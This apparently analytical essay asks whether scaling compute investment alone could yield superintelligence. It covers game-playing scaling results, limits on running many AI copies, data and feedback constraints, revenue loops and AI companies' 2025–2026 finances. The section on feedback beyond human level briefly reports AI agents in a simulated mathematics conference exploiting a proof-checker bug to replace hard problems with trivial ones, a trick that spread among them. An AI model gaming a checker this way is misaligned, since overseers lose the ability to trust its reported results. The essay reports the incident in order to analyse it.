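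The Stockfish 8 figures imply a gain of about 175 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but other measurements differ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures the program's progress with a formula from Stockfish's developers that implies 99 points per doubling, or about 330 per tenfold increase. Much of the difference probably comes from how much thinking time the program already has. In hobbyist tests on rebel13.nl's *Experiments* page, Stockfish 9 played against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. Doubling the time was worth 109 points when the slower side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The 45-point figure comes from just 100 games and could be off by about 40 points, but the gain from doubling declines steadily across most of the range.

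Draws rose from 55 to 67 percent over the same range. As both sides approach perfect play, extra compute has fewer mistakes to correct, and any improvement barely raises a rating that depends on winning. Chess therefore shows diminishing returns well above human level, but it is hard to tell how much of this is because play cannot get better than perfect.

Better algorithms also mattered a great deal. Stockfish 8 needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute to reach Kasparov's level than the programs of his time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute across chess programs from 1957 to 2019. That figure includes gains from both better hardware and better programs, so it fits the broad version of the question more closely than the strict one.

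### Hex and the price of thinking longer

In the Stockfish experiments, extra compute only let a finished program search further. Jones (2021) also varied training compute. Jones trained AlphaZero-type programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons.

The programs' strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Larger boards took more compute to master, but the points gained per tenfold increase stayed the same, so Jones could use experiments on small boards to predict the results of experiments that needed more compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

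Jones also found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more inference compute, the compute used during play. If the same rate held for a general AI system, the cheaper option would depend on how much the system was used. A company that had spent $10 billion on training and $1,000 on reasoning about an important problem could get the benefit of a tenfold larger training run by spending $15,000 on the reasoning instead. But if the company had so many customers that its total inference bill exceeded about two-thirds of its training bill, the larger training run would cost less than 15 times more reasoning on every task.

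Nobody has shown that the rate also holds for general models. Jones's programs could search a game tree in which every branch ended in a definite win or loss, but the plateau that Genewein and colleagues describe suggests that these models often cannot use extra time as effectively.

### Why games may be a special case

The rules of Hex fit in a paragraph, and a computer can simulate them perfectly. A program can therefore produce as many practice games as its owner can afford. The result of each game is also correct feedback at every level of skill, because a winning move earns a reward even if no human understands it.

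Most work offers neither advantage. A company cannot play out a merger a million times, and a scientist may wait years to learn whether a theory was right. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) compares the way language models learn most tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. Their training text describes the task and gives advice about it, but seldom records someone doing it.

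Ratings also make small advantages look large. In chess and Hex, only winning counts, so a program that is slightly better at every move beats its rival nearly every time. In medicine or engineering, though, slightly better decisions usually produce only slightly better results.

Thompson and colleagues found more modest gains outside games. In their data, ten times more computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by about a third of a degree and raised the accuracy of protein-structure predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Each further tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain, as in chess. These gains are useful and add up over many orders of magnitude, but they give no reason to expect a sudden leap. The researchers inferred them from historical records in which methods changed along with hardware, so the effect of compute alone may be somewhat different.

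### A million workers at once

The argument from many copies relies on computers' ability to copy software exactly, including what it has learned. It does not require any model to get better. Genewein and colleagues suppose that individual systems stop improving at about human level while effective compute keeps growing. Within a few years, companies could then run millions of systems, organise them into firms or research institutes, and start more whenever a project needed them.

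The number of copies is easy to estimate. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about 2. Hardware that trained a model on D tokens could therefore generate 3 × D tokens in the same time, if it ran as efficiently. For the previous section's 100-day run on a gigawatt campus, this gives

3 × 110 trillion tokens ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 38 million tokens per second

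If each copy thinks at ten tokens per second, the campus can run almost 4 million copies. Chips are usually much less efficient at generating text than at training, so 400,000 may be more realistic. Those copies would work day and night, for as many hours a year as about 1.7 million full-time employees. The standard for ASI, with 20,000 experts, requires about 200,000 years of work within one year, so one campus could supply more than eight times the necessary hours.

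The quality of those hours is much less certain. A system that matches the median person at most tasks lacks a physicist's expertise, and it is far from clear that a million typical people could do what 20,000 physicists do. People who spent ten years on a problem would also learn as they went, whereas today's models generally keep the same parameters once training ends. On the other hand, the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, and the argument is much stronger if "human-level" means expert-level.

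Copies could have organisational advantages. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. New copies could start with everything their predecessors knew. The same researchers doubt that scale would fail to produce ASI under these conditions, and think the harder question may be whether investment could continue long enough to provide that scale.

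### Work that copies cannot share

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that a million researchers would make a million times as much progress as one. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams with the same plan may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

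In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the labour and compute available, up to a ceiling set by how much current tools and organisation can keep productively busy. Researchers beyond that ceiling add nothing. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good enough simulator would raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once, but someone would first have to build it.

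The ceiling is a particular problem for investment without AI design work, because agents that reorganise themselves to work together better are doing part of the engineering that the question excludes. The ceiling stays where it was when the algorithms stopped changing in the strict version of the question, and rises only as fast as people invent better ways to organise the copies in the broad version.

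A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last takes as long with a million copies of an AI as with one, but a copy that runs ten times faster can finish it in a tenth of the time. Running the AI faster does little to shorten experiments in the physical world. Suppose the human experts' ten-year project includes two years of experiments that must happen one after another, such as successive clinical trials. Even if all the thinking took no time, the project would take two years, and the AI would miss the one-year target.

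Coordination also takes effort, although Trammell thinks AI might handle it better than people do. Identical copies need no years of schooling and can share code and results directly, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Hardly anyone has studied how much extra agents contribute, and Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups a fixed research problem to see when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

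Copies should therefore do best when a problem splits into many independent parts and a computer can test each result. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system's kernel. Finding one flaw seldom depends on having found another, so more copies can find more flaws. A group of human-level systems could easily become superhuman at a wide range of such work and still fall short of ASI, which has to be superhuman in virtually every domain.

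### From $10 billion to $1 trillion

In the simplest scenario, investment produces superintelligence by paying for a larger model. A company spends $10 billion training a system that turns out to be human-level. It then borrows money and spends $1 trillion training a larger system in the same way. The second system is superintelligent, although nobody improved the algorithms and no AI helped design it.

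The measures discussed so far give very different ideas of what a hundredfold increase in compute would buy.

| Measure | Effect of 100 times more compute |
|---|---|
| Reducible error in predicting text | 51 to 56 percent lower |
| Time horizon on software tasks, algorithms fixed | 8 times longer |
| Chess (Stockfish 8, more search) | Scores 88 percent against its former self |
| Hex (more training) | Scores 99.7 percent against its former self |

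If general intelligence scaled like Hex, the new system would completely outclass the old one. If it scaled like time horizons, a system that could handle month-long projects would become able to handle eight-month projects, which would be enormously valuable but far short of outperforming 20,000 experts. Patel estimates that compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, an increase of roughly this size, and GPT-4 was far more capable. However, OpenAI also changed its methods between the two, so compute doesn't explain all of the improvement.

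The scenario works only if superintelligence needs no more than 100 times the compute of human-level AI. Human-level AI must also be cheap enough that someone could afford that increase. If it cost $1 trillion, a hundredfold increase in compute would cost about as much as the world produces in a year.

The cost of scaling up a $10 billion training run a hundredfold depends on whether the $10 billion covers the whole data centre or only the share of its value that the run uses up. A 100-day run uses up only a little over $2 billion of a $41 billion campus, because the owner can use the equipment again. A run that used up $10 billion in that time would need between four and five campuses, which cost about $180 billion to build. A run a hundred times larger in the same 100 days would need about 450 campuses, at a cost of $18 trillion. A company with $1 trillion for construction could build only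 24, which would give it about 5.5 times the original compute in 100 days. To reach a hundredfold, it would have to train on all of them for the five years they last. The scenario is much easier to finance if the original $10 billion paid for the whole data centre.

The recipe would also need more training data. With the usual balance between parameters and data, 100 times more compute would be used to train a model 10 times larger on 10 times more data. If the first run used $10 billion worth of equipment, it would need about 230 trillion tokens, and the larger run would need about 2.3 quadrillion.

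In this scenario, the new hardware would be 100 times larger but the new model only 10 times larger, so the company could run 10 times as many copies as before, each more capable. Even if one copy fell short of superintelligence, many copies together might reach it. This seems more plausible than a single model making the whole leap, although the limits on parallel work would still apply.

It would also be strange for the company to spend $1 trillion on an old recipe without first asking its human-level system to improve it. The scenario is therefore unlikely, but it is still a useful test of what compute can do.

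### Too little data

Patel's sceptic gave an early and forceful version of the data objection. The sceptic extrapolated from scaling curves and estimated that an AI that could reliably write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of compute. Training it in the usual way would take about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist, a gap too large for small gains in efficiency to close.

The estimate of 10³⁵ operations now looks too high. A gigawatt campus would need more than seven million years to perform that many, yet Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. The sceptic assumed that models would go on learning mainly by predicting human text. Patel's believer replied that once a model gets even 1 attempt in 100 right, developers can reward the successes and train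 it on harder and harder tasks. Developers now do this on a large scale, and Genewein and colleagues find that the later stages of training have started to use more compute than text prediction.

The objection still partly holds against the strict version. Models can get worse when they train on their own unfiltered output, and good exercises take work to create. Reed cites the company Mechanize, whose engineers each spend about a week building a training environment to correct one observed weakness in a model. Investors could pay for thousands of such engineers, but they would then be buying human design work as well as compute. More chips help much more in fields where a computer can generate and mark the exercises.

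### Dependence on human concepts

A model trained on human writing learns to reason with human concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If today's models cannot invent such concepts, larger ones might master everything people know without going much beyond it.

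However, the thought experiment sets a high bar. Human scientists starting from pre-Newtonian knowledge took more than two centuries to reach relativity, and they needed new instruments and observations to do it. The standard for ASI covers only a decade of expert work, and in most decades most fields make progress using existing concepts.

Existing concepts also leave a lot of room for discovery. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with a highly effective move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Genewein and colleagues class such discoveries, along with automated proofs of new theorems, as exploration within a space that people have defined. They suggest that creating a new conceptual space, as quantum theory did, may be a hallmark of ASI. If ASI requires this, more compute might not be enough, because new physical concepts have to be tested by experiment, and experiments can be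 slow.

### Feedback beyond human level

Developers need some way to tell whether a model is improving. This gets harder once the model is better than the people judging it, and automatic tests can mislead. Reed reports that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading in SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the agents, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

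More compute could make this problem worse, because a stronger search is more likely to find any flaws in the test. The usual reply, that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, is true of a proof or a working program but much less so of a business strategy or a foreign policy, where even a good decision can turn out badly.

Reed goes further and argues that the feedback for most skills does not exist until someone acts in the real world. No simulation can reveal what customers will want, because the customers have not yet made their choices. This is quite a persuasive argument against Reed's target, the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly inside a closed data centre. It is weaker against the idea that investment could produce superintelligence, because investors can pay to put AI to work in hospitals, factories and offices, where it would collect the feedback that Reed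 thinks it needs. However, a model that learns to run a company from the results of running companies can learn only as fast as those results come in.

### Problems that brute force does not solve

Suppose a game offers ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each extra move requires ten times as much compute, so a company that relied on exhaustive search could double its budget repeatedly and look only a few more moves ahead. The compute needed for exhaustive search grows in a similar way for many practical problems, such as finding the best schedule or route.

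Strong chess programs avoid this by ignoring nearly all possible moves. Genewein and colleagues conclude that most breakthroughs have come from better ways of searching, and that just adding compute to a crude search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess.

That is a good argument against crude search, but modern models don't search crudely. Training uses compute to improve their judgement about where to look, as it did for AlphaZero under a fixed design. A superintelligence also doesn't need perfect answers. Chess programs beat every human player, even though no computer will ever search chess exhaustively. Still, any fixed design builds in assumptions about which solutions are worth considering, and Genewein and colleagues expect those assumptions to limit progress eventually. People would then have to find a better design, which the broad version permits and the strict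 version does not. Nobody knows whether that limit lies below superintelligence or far above it.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for many years, and Genewein and colleagues list several of the results. An OpenAI system proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain search problems take exponentially long in the worst case. Another system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and a computer has checked the proof.

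These results are the best evidence so far that long reasoning can achieve more than groups of experts do. Genewein and colleagues present them as work that today's models can do only with a great deal of compute. If much of that compute went into reasoning, the gains from longer reasoning may level off later in mathematics than in other fields.

The results are weaker evidence about what compute can do by itself. Genewein and colleagues do not give the amount of compute or the methods behind any of them, so it is hard to tell how much came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. It is also unclear how many attempts failed, how many copies worked on each problem, and how much people helped choose the problems and guide the search. If AI helped design the models or their training, the results are partly due to AI improving AI, which the question about investment alone excludes.

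Mathematics also shares the main advantages of board games, because its rules are exact and a proof checker can reward a correct argument that no human has thought of. The results extend the evidence from Hex to a far richer subject, but they do not show that the same approach would work where feedback is slow or ambiguous. A more direct test would be to give one unchanged model 1, 10 and 100 times as much compute on a fixed set of open problems, some outside mathematics, and publish the failures as well as the successes.

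## Can AI revenue pay for the next round of compute?

If a company can pay for ten times more compute with revenue from customers, spending can keep rising for as long as better AI earns more money, even if nobody believes in superintelligence. If revenue falls short, the build-out lasts only as long as investors are willing to cover the difference.

### How the loop works

The economic feedback loop depends on customers spending more on a more capable model because it can do new jobs or do old ones more reliably. Its developer then spends part of the extra revenue on chips to train the next model.

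Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this loop to accelerate with no help from AI research:

(elasticity of output to capability) × (elasticity of capability to training compute + elasticity of capability to data) > 1

Data is included because a growing business also generates and buys more of it. The condition assumes that new investment rises in proportion to output, which can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. One company's revenue can grow tenfold while GDP hardly changes, because customers can shift their spending to it. The loop through GDP works only if AI makes the whole economy larger.

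### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Let m be the product of the two elasticities along the compute path, ignoring data, so that 1 percent more compute eventually brings in m percent more revenue. Suppose the company always reinvests the same share s of its revenue Y, its chips never wear out, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations as the year before. With P for operations per dollar and T for the stock of compute,

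dT/dt = s · P · Y, where Y ∝ T^m

Compute can grow at a steady rate g only if both sides of the equation grow at that rate. The right side grows at ln 1.5 + m·g. Setting this equal to g gives g = ln 1.5 / (1 − m), so compute grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/(1 − m)) each year.

| m | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5× | none |
| 0.5 | 2.25× | 1.5× |
| 0.69 | 3.75× | 2.5× |
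| 0.8 | 7.6× | 5.1× |

A loop can therefore sustain rapid growth without reaching Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. At m = 0.69, revenue alone would keep physical compute growing 3.75-fold a year, as it did over the past decade.

At m = 1, the growth rate rises by half each year instead of settling, so compute that doubled in the first year would grow 2.8-fold in the second, 4.8-fold in the third and tenfold in the fourth. Cheaper chips cause that acceleration. If chips stopped getting cheaper, growth would stay at a constant percentage rate when m = 1, gradually slow when m is lower, and speed up only when m is higher. The formal threshold describes this case, because it holds all outside help constant.

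Nobody has measured m well, but earlier figures allow a rough guess. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that 1 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent, and horizons lengthened about 3.3-fold a year up to 2025. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies at four to five times a year. Revenue therefore rose by nearly 1.3 percent for every 1 percent that the horizon lengthened, and multiplying this by 0.45 gives an m of about 0.57. Cunningham and colleagues cite slower revenue growth, about threefold a year, which would make m about 0.42. With algorithms fixed, as in the strict version of the investment question, compute would then grow between 2-fold and 2.6-fold a year, which is fast but well below the historical pace.

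The loop is stronger in the broad version because revenue also pays for human researchers' experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' full condition includes a term for these experiments, and with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the return on experiments, that term nearly doubles the loop's strength. Revenue could then sustain the historical pace with an m of only 0.36, and acceleration would begin at about 0.51, which is between the two guesses.

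Both guesses are probably too high. Part of the revenue growth came from people hearing about ChatGPT and companies getting around to buying AI tools, and would have happened even if the models had not improved. If such adoption accounted for half of the growth rate, m would be between 0.2 and 0.3, and revenue could not sustain the historical pace even with human researchers improving the algorithms.

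### Train once, deploy many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more optimistic argument in *Train once, deploy many* (2025), written for Epoch AI. A company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. People can't be copied this way, so it makes sense to spend far more on training a model than on educating any human.

Their formula for output rests on two assumptions. First, twice as much inference compute, I, runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output. Second, a company can cut its training compute, T, by some factor x and get the same output by raising inference compute by x^c. Applying the second assumption until the training term disappears leaves

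output ∝ I · T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Jones found that in Hex, 10 times more training replaced 15 times more inference, which corresponds to a c of about 1.2.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. If it doubles only the inference, it runs twice as many copies of its model and gets twice the output. If it doubles both and c is 1, the copies are also twice as productive and output rises fourfold. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

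Erdil and Besiroglu say that companies can usually trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude. Increasing returns don't require an unlimited range, because a company can keep the two in a roughly constant proportion as it grows. But every product takes some minimum amount of computation (a model needs at least one operation to write a word, however much it was trained), so returns cannot increase forever.

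They also show what would happen if AI workers built chips and the economy reinvested everything it produced. With K for the number of chips and q for the share used in training,

dK/dt ∝ (1 − q) · K · T^c and dT/dt = q · K

Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute also doubles and the stock's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. In this model, chips never wear out and the factories never run short of anything else they need.

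However, the argument depends most on the assumption that prices stay the same. A company that quadruples its output normally has to cut its price to sell it all. Suppose a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity customers buy by 2 percent. To sell four times as much, the company has to halve its price, so doubling its compute only doubles its revenue (m = 1). If sales rise by only 1.5 percent for each 1 percent price cut, revenue rises about 1.6-fold and m is 0.67. If they rise by 3 percent, revenue rises 2.5-fold and the loop accelerates. So even if the technical argument for increasing returns is entirely right, whether revenue keeps pace with compute depends on how much more AI people would buy if it were cheaper.

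### What an hour of chip time could earn

Todd gives a reason to expect strong demand. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it could earn $20 an hour, or even $200. Companies would then build as many chips as they could, and Todd expects investment to reach trillions of dollars.

The gigawatt campus described earlier fits these assumptions reasonably well. Its $41 billion cost, spread over 420,000 chips and five years, comes to about $2.20 per chip-hour before electricity and staff. By the more cautious estimate, it could run 400,000 copies of a human-level system, or nearly one worker per chip. At $20 an hour, the campus would take in $74 billion a year and recover its construction cost in under seven months.

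Actual revenue is much lower. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If its compute cost $2 an hour, each chip-hour brought in a little over $4. This shows how much would have to change to reach Todd's scenario, but it isn't a fair test of that scenario, because current models cannot take over a knowledge worker's whole job and Anthropic also needs some of its chips for research.

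The high prices would also be hard to maintain. At $20 an hour, about 680 such campuses would take in $50 trillion a year, roughly the pay of all the world's workers according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Long before that point, AI workers would be competing mainly with one another. Employers would have no reason to pay a human wage for an AI if a rival offered the same one for $5. Chip owners would presumably also raise their rents, rather than keep charging $2 for something that earned $20. The first few companies to build human-level workers could make extraordinary profits, which could pay for a lot of compute, but those profits would be a poor guide to what later campuses would earn.

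### A model that would spend $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is the most developed attempt to put the whole loop into an economic model. The model has three connected parts. In the compute part, investment buys chips and pays for research that improves hardware and algorithms. In the automation part, more training and inference compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. In the production part, AI workers do those tasks alongside people, machines and natural resources, and the economy reinvests some of its output.

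In GATE, an imaginary social planner, rather than companies, chooses how much to invest so that a typical household is as well off as possible over its lifetime. Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That would pay for about 600 one-gigawatt campuses.

If full automation is worth close to the $50 trillion that workers earn in a year, having it six months sooner is worth about $25 trillion. A planner who is sure that enough compute will automate everything should therefore be willing to spend enormous sums to get there sooner. In GATE, that money comes out of current consumption and other investment, and the planner spends it well before AI has produced much. GATE is therefore an argument for spending ahead of revenue, and it provides little evidence on whether revenue could pay for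 the compute.

In the model, tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back production less than Potlogea and Ho expected, and growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They call the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They then made the model more conservative by adding costs for workers who change jobs, benefits of research that the developer cannot capture, and uncertainty about how much AI can automate. Growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Accounting for the benefits that developers cannot capture barely changed the initial investment. When Potlogea and Ho also added a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks, the initial investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than anyone was spending.

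Epoch AI does not believe the $25 trillion figure. When it released the GATE model, it gave a similar result, nearly $20 trillion a year, as an example of an unrealistic prediction, and warned against treating any of the model's outputs as precise forecasts. One problem is that GATE's AI workers can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. Another is that GATE assumes every task can eventually be automated with enough compute and innovation, which is much of the answer to the investment question.

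Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations for the gap between the model and real investment, such as fear of regulation or of special taxes on AI profits, but admit that they cannot identify the main one. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems reasonable, since even a small chance of replacing $50 trillion of labour is worth a lot. But a company can only spend what it earns or can raise, and it doesn't earn the benefits that go to everyone else.

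GATE also doesn't model superintelligence. Training compute is useful in the model because it automates more human tasks, so once AI can do them all, spending on training falls to zero. The model may help explain how investment could lead to human-level AI, but it can't represent the value of AI that surpasses human abilities.

### Anthropic's accounts

Company accounts are a better test of whether the loop is working. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public in the United States. It added its third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from the two versions as reported by Tully, Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the investment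 research firm Sacra. The first-quarter profit figures follow from the half-year totals. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
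| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Until the summer, Anthropic's finances were almost exactly what the loop requires. At the end of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, and two quarters later it earned three times as much per dollar. Revenue also grew fast enough to pay for much more compute. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and about $5 billion on everything else. If those other costs had stayed the same, third-quarter revenue would have covered them and twice as much compute as in the second quarter.

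The third quarter was weaker, but Anthropic would have made an operating profit instead of a loss without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is also equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year, within the range Todd gives for the industry. More recent figures suggest slower growth. Sacra reports that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If that continued, revenue would grow about 2.3-fold a year, slightly more slowly than hardware spending, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.

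Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which the company says costs significantly more than compute it orders years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single growing firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but Anthropic is now large enough, and capacity scarce enough, that fast growth makes its compute more expensive. This is a problem for the loop because an extra dollar of revenue then buys less compute than in the worked example.

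Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. A year earlier, the company was losing cash. The $6.6 billion would pay for about a sixth of a one-gigawatt campus, and Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending. Anthropic's current revenue covers its current compute, but it would have to grow several times larger to cover the commitments.

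### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI filed its own registration confidentially, so the best figures come from audited 2025 accounts that reached the press. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $3.40 the year before.

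*OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, divides OpenAI's spending into $19.2 billion for research and development, $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $9.1 billion for running the models for users and general administration. Revenue exceeded that last amount by about $4 billion. OpenAI lost money because it spent almost one and a half times its revenue on developing the next models, not because of the cost of answering users' questions alone. More than half of the research budget went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

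The Chinese news agency 财联社, in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), quotes a person familiar with the accounts who puts OpenAI's loss at only $8 billion, excluding non-cash items. But this figure leaves out compute that OpenAI paid for with Microsoft credits, which will eventually run out.

In 2025, OpenAI's customers paid for the models they were using, and investors paid for most of the next ones. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue came much closer to covering both. The figures show that revenue can catch up with compute costs within a few quarters when a product sells well. They aren't evidence that OpenAI's business is worse, because they cover different years and a lot changed between them.

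### Who pays

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's growth. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million. A year earlier, 950 customers had reached $100,000. Few consumers use Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use it in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

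This is encouraging for the loop, because businesses can pay for AI out of the money they would otherwise spend on wages, which is far more than households spend on software. Existing customers are also buying more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Some of them were probably still rolling AI out to their staff, but such a large increase is hard to explain without better models, and it is the strongest evidence here that capability drives revenue.

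### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI capability falls quickly. Todd writes that the number of AI copies at a fixed level of capability that the same chips can run often rises more than tenfold a year. A company that kept selling the same model, and cut its price as its costs fell, would have to sell ten times as much each year to earn the same revenue.

Anthropic's prices have not yet fallen nearly that fast, because it keeps replacing its models with better ones. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent. AI companies appear to earn most of their money from their lead over cheaper rivals, and they have to keep renewing that lead.

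This creates a problem, unrelated to scaling laws, for the strict version of the investment question. Suppose one company froze its algorithms and spent all its money on chips, while its rivals made their algorithms three times as efficient each year. After two years, the rivals could offer the same capability with a ninth of the compute. The first company would have to match their prices, and would soon have no money left for chips. The strict version could work commercially only if all companies stopped improving their algorithms at the same time, or if one was so far ahead that it could ignore its rivals.

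### What could weaken the loop

Competition may pass most of the benefits of AI to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The value people placed on the chatbots was far above what the companies earned. This weakens the loop only if the companies' share of the value shrinks as AI improves, because m then falls. If they always captured 10 percent of the value they created, their revenue would grow as fast as the value did.

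Todd thinks this is unlikely while progress is fast, since a few leading companies can offer something much better than cheap older models. Anthropic's third quarter gives some support to both views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive and OpenAI had released an impressive one. Customers were willing to pay for the best model, but they readily looked elsewhere. Money that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still buys compute. A price war would be more serious, because customers would keep the money.

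Adoption is another weak point. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Much of the survey period came before AI agents could do long tasks, so the results may understate what newer models can do. But Anthropic's revenue cannot keep growing at this speed without a visible effect on its customers. If it grew 4.5-fold a year, it would go from $80 billion to $50 trillion in a little over four years. Long before then, AI companies would need either a large share of what the world now pays its workers or a much bigger economy, and the surveyed executives did not expect changes anywhere near that large.

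Demand for AI could also run out. Todd imagines that everyone might one day have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision, at which point another chip would earn less than it cost. Similarly, electric light changed how people lived, but a household with enough lamps does not keep buying more. AI might do an unusually wide range of work and still accounts for a small part of the economy, so demand does not look close to saturated. But it could saturate sooner if AI became excellent at software and mathematics and stayed mediocre at most other work.

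If revenue leveled off, compute could grow only through cheaper chips and ordinary economic growth, and Todd estimates that economic growth would take about 25 years to double what the world could afford to spend. A slowdown could also reinforce itself, since leading companies can charge high prices partly because their models improve so quickly. If the improvements became smaller, cheaper rivals would catch up and the leaders' revenue would fall, leaving them less money for the compute that might have restored their lead.

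## Why do companies and lenders spend ahead of revenue?

AI revenue does not yet cover the cost of the capacity now under construction. A few technology companies cover most of the difference with large profits from their other businesses and, increasingly, with money borrowed from investors.

### The bill for 2026

Four companies account for much of the world's spending on AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much each expects to spend this year on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets.

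| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

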